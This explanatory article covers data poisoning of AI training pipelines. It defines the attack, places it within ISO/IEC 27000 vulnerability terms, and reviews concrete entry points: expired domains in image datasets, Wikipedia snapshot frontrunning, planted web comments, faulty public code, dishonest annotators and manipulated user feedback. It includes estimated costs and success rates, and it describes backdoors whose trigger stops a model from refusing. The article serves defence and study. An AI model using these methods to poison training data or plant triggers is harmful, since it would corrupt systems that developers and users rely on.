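# Data poisoning: how attackers exploit weaknesses in AI training pipelines, and the defences against it

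## What is data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that the finished model fails or behaves in a way the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The attacker does not need to tamper with the model directly, because the developer trains it as usual and the training algorithm fits the planted examples along with the genuine ones. Training data can therefore have vulnerabilities, which the security standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines as weaknesses of an asset or control that a threat can exploit.

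Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some papers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include attackers who alter the training procedure and give the victim a corrupted model. They call tampering with the procedure "model poisoning". A model poisoner runs the training and can change its objective, while a data poisoner can influence someone else's training run only through its data.

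### The stages of training

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust these weights by training the model in stages, each with its own data.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that developers gather mostly from the web, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. Many leading developers do not publish what they train on, so the best figures come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports 10.5 trillion for a Japanese family of models. One of the Japanese team's sources, a web collection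 called FineWeb, holds 24.5 billion documents, too many for staff to read. To pick out the educational pages, the team had an existing AI model grade 450,000 documents, trained a small classifier on the grades, and ran the classifier over the whole collection. That took 128 graphics processors about a day and a half.

Both projects then add a stage called mid-training, which uses text chosen to strengthen particular skills such as mathematics or question answering. Olmo 3 uses 100 billion tokens in this stage, and LLM-jp-4 uses 1.2 trillion.

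Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. *Instella* (2025) describes a small open model fine-tuned on 2.3 million such pairs. The fine-tuning set for LLM-jp-4 contained 5.4 billion tokens, roughly one two-thousandth of the pretraining data. One part of that set, a collection of safety-related examples, had only 1,462 entries. The team repeated the collection sixteen times to increase its effect on the model, so any poisoned example in it would have been repeated sixteen times too.

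The last large body of data is preference data, judgements of which of several answers is better. In the older method, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), developers train a separate "reward model" on thousands of human rankings, then use its scores to push the language model toward answers people would favour. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Liu and colleagues used it with about 144,000 pairs for one model and 155,000 for the other. An AI model judged the answers, so any bias it had could have passed into the data. Olmo 3 goes through a further round of reinforcement learning on problems, including some whose answers a program can check.

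The stages after mid-training use far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts their total for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under one per cent of the pretraining data. An attacker therefore faces different problems at different stages. Almost anyone can add text to the vast pretraining collection, but few people can reach the much smaller files used later, which shape how the model answers.

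### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Several other attacks also feed a model bad material, and two of them have "poisoning" in their names. But all of them happen after training is over.

An adversarial input might be a photograph that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too faint for a person to notice. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit the term, as most researchers do, to cases where the attacker manipulates the finished model's input and has no access to the training data.

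Prompt injection is the equivalent problem for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker's text is mixed in with the developer's instructions, and the model acts on it. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw they compare to the one behind decades of database attacks. The text can come from the user, or from a web page or email that the system reads while doing a task for someone else.

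Retrieval poisoning corrupts the documents that a model draws on when it answers. Many products search a collection of documents for relevant passages and add them to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If an attacker corrupts the collection, the answers go wrong. Because the collection is separate from the model's weights, the owner can stop a bad document from doing further harm by deleting it, without retraining the model.

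Memory poisoning is harder to classify. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and an attacker who adds a false note can expect it to last. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), the threat analyst David Kasabji describes a falsehood that "gets planted once and may be recalled and acted on weeks later". That persistence resembles data poisoning, but an owner who finds the false note can delete it, whereas a model's weights contain no corresponding entry to delete.

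The same doctored web page could be used in more than one of these attacks. An assistant might read it, and a crawler might later collect it for the next model's pretraining. The classification depends on whether the weights change. *Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between examples in a user's prompt, which leave the weights unchanged, and examples used for fine-tuning, which alter them. From here on, "data poisoning" means only the corruption of training data.

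### What attackers want

Attackers have three main goals: to damage the model's performance in general, to cause an error on one chosen target, or to plant a backdoor. One early study of a spam filter gives examples of the first two.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most indicative words in each new message. In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter every week or so on the mail it receives, so anyone who can email the organisation can write some of its training data. The researchers call this the contamination assumption.

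To cause general damage, Nelson and colleagues composed spam that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the recipient correctly marks these messages as spam, ordinary words get bad scores and legitimate mail starts to land in the junk folder. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter became so unreliable that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on, and a user who switches it off sees all the spam. The researchers acknowledge that the one per cent figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the emails are so long. At two per cent of messages, the planted text already contained more than six times as many tokens as all the other messages combined.

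An attacker can also poison a spam filter to block a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The filter learns to associate those words with spam, while handling most other mail much as before. Researchers tested this attack on 20 target emails, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets.

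The dictionary attack is also easier to detect than the bid-blocking attack. The Berkeley team tried removing any training email that made the filter noticeably worse on a sample of known mail. This caught every dictionary email with no false alarms. It could not distinguish the bid-blocking emails from ordinary spam, because the message they targeted had not arrived yet. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues write that general damage usually shows up in routine performance measures, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

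A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In the best-known early case, from 2017, researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in training images and gave those images the wrong label. Fendley and colleagues explain that a model with this kind of backdoor learns to associate the trigger with the wrong answer but behaves normally on clean inputs. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase that stops the model from refusing harmful requests. A backdoor is usually harder for an attacker to achieve than the other goals, because someone must first gain access to the training data and later put the trigger in the finished model's input.

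The names for these goals vary between papers. Nelson and colleagues class the vanishing bid as an attack on availability, because wanted mail fails to arrive, whereas the NIST taxonomy classes targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity, because the model gives a wrong answer. The difference matters little, but it can confuse someone who reads both.

### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A reported success rate means little without one.

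The SpamBayes study shows how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. Its attackers could write the body of an email but not most of the header, and the recipient would always label the result as spam. They differed in how much they knew about the message they hoped to block. In SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack email does not alter the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the overall spam score of a message that contains it. So the best attack includes every word the future message might contain. The dictionary attack and the bid-blocking attack both apply this rule, but with different knowledge of the message. An attacker who knows nothing about it needs the whole dictionary, while one who knows its text needs only the words in it.

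Researchers roughly classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing, and grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and researchers mainly use them to test defences against the worst case. Fendley and colleagues point out that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test attacks on it beforehand. That assumption seems generous for a secret commercial pipeline, but it is true for Olmo 3, whose makers release the data and the code.

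What an attacker can change depends a lot on who controls the labels. If the attacker does, mislabelling a few examples may be enough. Often someone else does the labelling. For instance, attackers can submit files to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus tools label them. A clean-label poison is an example that does its damage even though its label looks correct to a human checker. The dictionary emails fit that description well, since they really were spam.

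### From malicious errors to the open web

The theory of data poisoning predates the attacks. In 1984, Leslie Valiant set out a mathematical model of learning from examples, which he extended the next year to allow for errors. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, Kearns and Li asked how many errors any learner could tolerate if an adversary chose them.

In Kearns and Li's model, the learner draws examples one at a time. With probability β, an adversary supplies the example and can make it anything; otherwise the example is honest. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answer and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε unless β is less than ε/(1 + ε), however much data or computing time it has. For 90 per cent accuracy, ε is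 0.1 and the limit is about 9 per cent of the examples.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Take two rules that disagree about two rare cases, u and w. If the first rule is right, u makes up a share ε of the honest positive examples and w never appears among them. If the second is right, u and w switch roles. The adversary always plants the missing case. Under the first rule the learner then sees u at a rate of (1 − β)ε and w at a rate of β, and under the second rule those rates swap. When β equals (1 − β)ε, that is, when β = ε/(1 + ε), the two streams are identical. The adversary does the same with the negative examples, so the learner can only guess which rule is right.

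The limit is so tight because the errors are malicious. When the errors are random mistakes in the labels, Kearns and Li note, algorithms for some problems can cope with any rate below one half. Their bound, however, concerns overall accuracy. It doesn't set a minimum amount of corrupted data needed to change a single prediction or plant a backdoor, and a trained model can be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still be wrong on the one input an attacker cares about. Theorists still use the malicious-noise model, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a harsher version in which the adversary also picks which examples to corrupt.

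Practitioners first encountered the problem in spam filtering. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. The NIST taxonomy dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, but the Dalhousie experiment arguably counts as an earlier one.

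For a long time, the assumption that attackers can contaminate training data applied to a narrow class of systems, mainly security tools that retrain on material their opponents send them. It now applies generally, because developers gather trillions of tokens from the open web, where some of the people supplying the data may have reasons to interfere. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Some of those datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

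## What counts as a vulnerability in machine learning under ISO/IEC 27000?

An attacker can buy a lapsed web domain and change its pages, and a model trained on those pages may then behave incorrectly. This can happen without a break-in to the developer's systems, a leaked password or a malfunctioning program. The ISO/IEC 27000 series, a set of standards on managing information security that the international bodies ISO and the IEC publish jointly, provides a widely used vocabulary for working out what was weak in such a case.

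### Assets, threats, controls and risk

An asset is anything that has value to an organisation. ISO/IEC 27002 (2022), the series' catalogue of security measures, separates primary assets, which are information and business processes, from the supporting assets they rely on, such as hardware, software and staff. A developer's training set and the process of labelling it are primary assets, while the servers that store the data and the people who label it are supporting assets.

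A threat is a potential cause of an incident that could harm the organisation. ISO/IEC 27005 (2022), the guide to managing risk, lists human, environmental and technical sources of risk, and the human ones can be unintentional. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions and mislabels a thousand images is a threat in this sense. Data poisoning involves only threat actors, who act deliberately, but a developer with a damaged dataset may not be able to tell sabotage from a mistake.

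Threats exploit vulnerabilities, and a control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. ISO/IEC 27000 defines risk abstractly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC 27005 notes that people usually describe a risk by its sources, the events that might follow, their consequences and their likelihood. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls.

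These terms fit the bid-blocking attack on the SpamBayes filter. The asset is the mail the organisation uses to retrain its filter, and the threat actor is the contractor. The vulnerability is that outsiders can write some of that mail. The event is a retraining run that includes the contractor's spam, and the consequence is that the customer never sees the rival's bid. The control the researchers tried also had a weakness, because it checked training emails only against known mail, which could not include the bid.

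### The definition before and after 2026

The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 defined a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or control" that one or more threats can exploit, according to the wording quoted by the security consultancy Oneconsult.

The words "or control" matter a good deal for data poisoning because they make weaknesses in a defence count as vulnerabilities too. A company that filters its training data would therefore list the filter's weaknesses, including what it fails to catch, alongside those of the data. An attacker can also learn from a control what to aim for. The LLM-jp-4 team used a classifier to pick out educational web pages, so an attacker who knew that would have a reason to write poison in the style of a textbook.

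A new edition of ISO/IEC 27000 replaced the 2018 one in July 2026. Its foreword states that "it is no longer a terminology document" and that it defines only the terms it uses itself. According to ISO27001security's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, a post on a specialist website, the new edition drops 65 definitions and keeps 12. The draft that ISO circulated in 2025, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 27000*, had 13 definitions, including risk, control and consequence but not vulnerability, threat or asset.

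Anyone who cites "the ISO/IEC 27000 definition" of a vulnerability is therefore probably citing the superseded edition. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27000*, the cut was an ISO policy decision, but the official definitions are still available online in ISO's Online Browsing Platform and the IEC's Electropedia. ISO/IEC 27002 and 27005 have their own lists of terms. Neither standard was under revision in September 2025, according to a status table from the Japanese organisation JIPDEC (2025).

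The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000 defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that threats can exploit. The newer wording in ISO/IEC 27005 refers to a weakness of an asset or control that can be exploited to cause an event with a negative consequence. Under that wording, if anyone can edit an abandoned dataset that nobody uses, it is hard to call the open editing a vulnerability until somebody trains a model on the data. The difference is small in practice, because both standards define a threat partly by the harm it can cause.

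ISO/IEC 27005 does not define "asset". It refers readers to the latest edition of ISO/IEC 27000 for terms missing from its own list, but that edition defines only a dozen terms. The definition in ISO/IEC 27002 is the one to use instead. None of these standards is specific to AI, which the series covers in a separate document, ISO/IEC 27090.

### Lists of weaknesses in machine learning

*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct application of the ISO/IEC 27000 series to machine learning. It lists the assets involved in building and running a machine-learning system, then identifies the weaknesses that each kind of attack could exploit. For data poisoning, it identifies nine weaknesses across four assets.

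| Asset | Weaknesses that data poisoning can exploit |
|---|---|
| Data source | No process for judging whether the source is trustworthy; no controls to prevent or limit poisoning; no process for detecting it |
| Dataset | The same three, and no process for making the dataset resilient to poison |
| Learning mechanism | The mechanism is vulnerable to data poisoning |
| Trained model | No process for removing or reducing the effects of poison |

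The list of assets includes the trained model, even though a data poisoner never touches it. Kawamoto and colleagues followed the flow of data from each asset to the next because the harm appears when people use the system, perhaps long after someone changed the data.

Eight of the nine weaknesses are missing processes or controls, which is a little odd because the survey's own definition of a vulnerability mentions only assets. The simplest reading is that an asset is weak if nobody protects it. A list of missing controls can also be falsely reassuring, because a company could introduce every process in the table and still have a detector that misses most poisoned data. Under the 2018 definition, that poor detector would be a vulnerability.

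The ninth entry, for the learning mechanism, is circular because it effectively lists vulnerability to poisoning as the reason an algorithm can be poisoned. The matching control is to choose a more resilient training method, such as training several models on different samples of the data and combining their outputs.

The survey also separates ordinary security flaws from those particular to machine learning. Before changing any training examples, an attacker may need to carry out what the researchers call a pre-attack, such as exploiting a bug in the software that delivers the data. That bug is an ordinary vulnerability, which established security standards already cover. The machine-learning part begins when the model learns from the altered examples. The taxonomy is limited to supervised learning, in which every example comes with a correct answer, so it does not strictly cover pretraining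 on web text, although most of the nine weaknesses also apply there.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had made a similar list just over a year earlier in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). The agency reviewed more than 200 documents, consulted an expert group and matched vulnerabilities to threats in a table. Eleven of the vulnerabilities relate to poisoning, which in ENISA's usage includes tampering with the model itself. A separate row for attacks on labels lists only the use of unreliable sources to label data.

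ENISA's list is less tidy than the survey's but in some ways more useful. Several entries concern data, such as "use of uncontrolled data" and having no way to detect poisoned samples. Others concern the organisation. A team may never have considered which attacks its system could face, or may not have defined normal operation, which makes a compromise hard to recognise. "Poor access rights management" appears under poisoning and four other headings, including data leaks and human error, so fixing it can reduce other risks as well as poisoning. The list also includes "model easy to poison", which is circular in the same way as the survey's entry for the learning mechanism.

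Neither list rates how much each weakness matters. ENISA acknowledges that nobody had tested the machine-learning controls in depth or standardised how to apply them, and recommends that organisations assess the risks of their own uses.

### A support chatbot

Suppose a broadband company fine-tunes its support chatbot once a month on conversations that customers rated as helpful, after a filter removes abuse and personal details. A fraudster wants the chatbot to send people with billing problems to a fake helpline. The fraudster uses ordinary customer accounts to get the chatbot to repeat the fake number, then rates those conversations as helpful.

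| Term | In this example |
|---|---|
| Asset | The set of rated conversations, and the support service that depends on it |
| Threat actor | A fraudster with ordinary customer accounts |
| Weakness of the asset | Any customer can add to the set, which is small enough for one person's contributions to matter |
| Weakness of the control | The filter does not check facts, and the ratings come from the people who supply the conversations |
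| Event | The company trains the next version on the fraudster's conversations |
| Consequence | The chatbot gives out the false number, and customers hand over their card details |
| Possible controls | A limit on conversations per account; a record of where each conversation came from; staff review; test questions before release; a block on phone numbers that are not the company's |

The ratings are the weakness a security review could most easily miss. The company introduced them to improve quality, and they work well enough while customers are honest. But they also select the fraudster's poisoned conversations for training, which lowers quality. A review that looked only for weaknesses in the data would note that customers can write to it, but might count the ratings as protection.

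Other weaknesses matter when the threat actor is different. A contractor who stores the conversations could edit them directly, which a limit per account would not prevent. The company would need tighter access rights, or digital signatures that reveal whether anyone has changed a file. There may also be no attacker. If many customers confidently repeat an old refund rule and rate the chatbot as helpful when it agrees, the chatbot may learn the wrong rule. This exploits the same weakness in the asset, although it is not data poisoning. A test question about refunds could catch the error.

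ISO/IEC 27005 lists several ways to treat a risk, including avoiding the activity that causes it, changing its likelihood or consequences, sharing it through insurance or a contract, and keeping it by an informed decision. The company could avoid this risk by training only on answers that its own staff wrote, though the chatbot would miss some of what it could learn from real conversations. A limit per account makes a successful attack less likely. Blocking unknown phone numbers leaves the model poisoned but prevents most of the harm from this attack. The block would not stop someone who wanted the chatbot to misstate the refund rule, so some residual risk would remain, and a manager with the authority to accept it would have to decide whether to do so.

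### Is it a flaw or an inherent property?

None of these controls repairs the learning algorithm, and it is not obvious that the algorithm needs repair. A typical software vulnerability is a mistake in the code, such as writing past the end of a program's allocated memory, that developers can fix with a patch. The chatbot's training run contained no such mistake. Fine-tuning is meant to make a model learn from a modest number of examples, and the LLM-jp-4 team repeated its safety examples to give them more influence. An algorithm that ignored small groups of examples would resist some poison, but it would also fail to learn rare but true facts.

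Some definitions of a vulnerability seem to leave this out. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 29147:2018*, a summary of the standard on disclosing vulnerabilities, describes a vulnerability as behaviour or a set of conditions that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". It is hard to say which policy an algorithm violates by fitting its data. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry, collects many definitions from US government publications, one of which covers only software errors that permit or cause unintended behaviour. A researcher who reports such an error can expect the vendor to fix it, but cannot expect a vendor to stop its models learning from examples.

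The label may also be too broad to help. Every model that learns from data is open to poisoning to some degree, so an engineer cannot use the entry "model easy to poison" to decide which of two systems needs attention. Part of the problem is mathematical, because no patch can remove the limit that Kearns and Li proved for learning from malicious errors. That limit concerns overall accuracy, however, which is not the fraudster's target. On this view, susceptibility to poisoning is a property of learning, and a company should manage it as a standing risk.

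The case for calling it a vulnerability starts with the ISO definitions, which do not require that somebody made a mistake or that a fix exists. Before its 2022 revision, ISO/IEC 27002 stated that processes, systems, networks and people "have inherent vulnerabilities". A receptionist who likes to help strangers, for instance, can fall for a con artist. Employers want receptionists to be helpful, but security teams still treat the helpfulness as a weakness and limit what a receptionist can unlock.

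Other definitions are also broad. RFC 4949, an internet security glossary quoted in InterPARES Trust's *vulnerability*, includes weaknesses in design as well as in implementation and operation. It adds that most systems have vulnerabilities without being too flawed to use. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, notes a still broader definition, the susceptibility of an asset and its service to disruption, which easily covers learning algorithms.

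Susceptibility to poisoning also varies between training methods, and engineers can reduce it, so it seems less like a condition outside anyone's control. A practical reason to call it a vulnerability is that a company that reserves the word for things it can patch may leave poisoning out of its risk assessment, or assume that a fully updated system is safe from it.

The argument for counting it as a vulnerability is stronger, at least under the ISO definitions. The objections are mostly about whether the label is useful, and they are a good reason to be specific. The broadband company can act on the finding that customers supply both the conversations and the ratings, but not on the finding that the model is easy to poison. Calling a weakness a vulnerability also doesn't commit anyone to removing it. Under ISO/IEC 27005, an organisation identifies vulnerabilities as a step towards assessing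 a risk, which it may then decide to accept. Kawamoto and colleagues similarly call the weaknesses of trained models vulnerabilities, while accepting that current methods cannot remove them completely and recommending several layers of controls elsewhere in the system.

Web pages raise a separate problem because they belong to other people. ISO defines an asset by its value, not by who owns it, so a stranger's website can be an asset to a developer who trains on it. But the developer cannot choose the site's passwords, renew its domain or stop its owner from rewriting it. Kawamoto and colleagues allow for data sources that nobody manages, such as the roadsides that a self-driving car records, and concede that developers who collect data directly from the outside world may be unable to keep out poisoned data. Most web pages, by contrast, do have someone in charge, but that person usually has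 no obligation to the developer.

It is therefore more useful to look for the weakness at the point where the developer copies the page. The developer can check whether a domain has changed hands, or whether a page still matches the version someone reviewed when compiling the dataset. If nobody makes those checks, that is a weakness in the developer's own process, and the developer can correct it without the website owner's help.

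## Where can an attacker get data into a training pipeline?

After gathering web pages, developers also collect strangers' code, pay contractors to judge answers, learn from their users' ratings and download datasets that other people put together. An attacker can get data in at any of these points, but some cost much more to exploit than others, and at some the attacker has little control over what the model finally learns from.

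### Lists of links

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set, and measured the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could make such changes, both of which require little money or skill.

The first attack exploits the way maintainers publish large image datasets. LAION-5B covers five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy make it risky to hand out copies. The maintainers therefore publish a list of each image's web address and caption, and users download the images from their original hosts, perhaps years later. By then an address may return a different image from the one the maintainers saw, so the researchers call the attack split-view poisoning.

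An attacker can replace images in a dataset by taking over a lapsed domain that hosts them. Once the owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone else can register it and put new files at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new files. The weakness is that images can change after the maintainers last looked at them, and the missing control was a check that each downloaded file still matches the original.

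In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 0.29 and 6.48 per cent of the images were on expired domains, with the highest share in the oldest dataset. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M for $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images were already for sale for under $1,000 in total.

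The attack only matters if people still download the images this way. To find out, the researchers bought six domains per dataset, answered every request with an error message and studied the traffic. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker cannot edit the captions, but can choose which captioned images to replace. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers picked addresses whose captions contained a word such as "apple", and replaced the images there with one unrelated picture. They wanted a model trained on the altered copy to label that picture as an apple. With 1,000 replacements per target, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, this worked for 60 per cent of the targets. A similar attack, intended to make an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, worked for 90 per cent of them.

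The reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Two older face datasets did come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, but most of the scripts people used to download the images ignored the hashes.

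The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now come with hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the attack. They found one domain whose images had changed under a new owner, but that owner was a speculator showing advertisements.

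### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia lets almost anyone change an article, and its editors undo most vandalism quickly. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers train on snapshots that it publishes twice a month. If a malicious edit is on the page when the snapshot program reaches it, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

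The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach a given article. Wikipedia published each snapshot's start time, and the program worked through articles in numerical order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach an article by adding the article's delay in the previous snapshot to the new start time. This prediction was usually correct to within about 30 minutes. The article's time in the previous snapshot was also uncertain by about 30 minutes, so the researchers assumed that an attacker could get within an hour of the right moment. About 32 per cent of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit.

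From these figures they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles in one snapshot. The figure is much lower than 32 per cent because they counted an edit as too late whenever the program might already have passed the article. They also assumed that the attacker would make only one attempt per article. In other ways the estimate favours the attacker. They chose the best timing with hindsight, and anyone who edited hundreds of thousands of articles in a day would run into rate limits and bans. They made no edits themselves, so nobody has tested the figure.

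Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets, because a shorter snapshot is easier to predict. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3 per cent. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting a day before finalising a snapshot so that it could include editors' corrections.

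### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a modern training set. Most of the text comes from ordinary websites. An attacker usually can't edit these sites, but many of them publish readers' comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set.

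They multiplied three probabilities, using pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most open training sets:

- 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages had a comment section.
- 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software reduced the page to plain text.
- 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's training data.

The result is about 0.13 per cent of all pages. Wikipedia makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in the Olmo 3 collection, so comments give attackers more places to insert data than Wikipedia does, although no attacker could post on every page that allows comments.

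Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents in the training set were enough for a backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13 per cent per page, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many in. But most of those pages have no comment section, and the attacker can skip them. On Graf and colleagues' figures, about 4 per cent of posted comments would reach the training set, so the attacker would need to post about 6,300, which software can do.

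Those numbers depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text, rather than posting on real sites, and assumed that every site with comments would accept one from the attacker. Spam filters and login requirements would block some of those comments. The survival rate could also differ with another developer's filters.

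The developer's filtering fails in this case because it judges whole pages, and a short planted comment barely changes the score of a long, well-written article. The researchers suggest removing comments before filtering, or applying stricter rules to them.

An attacker can't get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements on other people's sites. A browser fetches the advertisement after the page has loaded, but Common Crawl saves the page as the server first sends it, without the advertisement.

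### Public code

Developers who want a model to write software train it on code from public repositories, mostly on GitHub. An attacker needs only a free account to publish entire files there. Other programmers review changes to popular projects, but nobody has to approve what people upload to their own repositories.

The main control is automatic filtering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested the published filters of StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, on code from Poison Fountain, a service that produces deliberately faulty text and code for website owners to feed to AI companies' crawlers. The code looks normal, but three annotators who checked a sample found faults in 66.5 per cent of it, such as reversed logic or misuse of a real software library. The filters check whether code is well formed, and the service's code was, so they passed 93.6 per cent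 of it, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary GitHub files. Filtering barely changed the proportion of faulty code, since 65.2 per cent of the checked samples that passed were faulty.

Zhang and colleagues did not upload the code or train a model on it, so they showed only that the filters would let it through. Faulty code also differs from a targeted attack. In two attacks that Fendley and colleagues review, the attackers hid insecure examples in docstrings, which are explanatory notes inside code. A docstring does nothing when the program runs, so a human reviewer may skip it and a test of the program won't detect it, but the model still trains on it.

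Scammers may already be poisoning models by accident. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) reports that commercial models put the addresses of scam websites into code when they answered ordinary requests from programmers. The suspected source is the web pages and code the models trained on, where scammers may have posted the addresses only to fool people.

### Paid annotators

Developers often hire contractors, sometimes through another company, to write answers for fine-tuning and to supply preference data. This labelling process is vulnerable because many judgements are matters of opinion, so a dishonest choice can look like an unusual taste. The attacker needs to get hired, or to bribe or impersonate someone who already has the job.

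An attacker who writes model answers chooses every word, and so has more control than one who compares answers and can only pick the wrong one. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which an annotator reverses preference labels to push the model towards harmful answers. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) treats reversing labels separately from adding new pairs of answers, which gives the attacker more freedom but usually requires more access.

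Developers can give the same pair to several annotators, or mix in questions whose answers they already know. These checks catch careless workers, but are less likely to catch someone who judges honestly except on one subject, unless the test questions cover that subject. If a contractor hires and checks the annotators, the developer may not know who they are.

### User feedback and conversation logs

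Many chatbots ask users to mark an answer with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and some developers train on the votes. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to vote. Unlike annotators who write example answers, users cannot write the replies they rate, so developers have often assumed that this feedback is fairly safe.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows a way around the restriction. A simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. The randomness matters because the attacker couldn't vote for a false statement the model never produced, and voting for one it always produced would teach it little.

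In the main experiment the researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, one in ten of them poisoned. The false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The attack raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose the false description from 5 per cent to 51 per cent, or to 65 per cent if the attacker had also included the question "What is a Wag?" in the request. When the researchers let the attacker write the training examples directly, instead of only voting on answers, the figure reached 97 per cent.

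The attack had much less effect when the model answered in its own words. At that dose, the model went back to what it had known before about the wag and a set of false financial headlines. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16 per cent of answers, but no real attacker is likely to supply half of a developer's feedback. The attack worked better on habits than on facts. The model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it already knew the insecure method and only had to prefer it. Direct preference optimization, the training method used for LLM-jp-4, gave smaller effects of 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. Commercial developers may also filter votes in ways the team could not test.

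Conversation logs, like those of the broadband company's chatbot, have a related weakness, because users write half of the material and can influence the chatbot's replies. An attacker can get around per-account limits by opening more accounts.

### Fine-tuning services and text from other models

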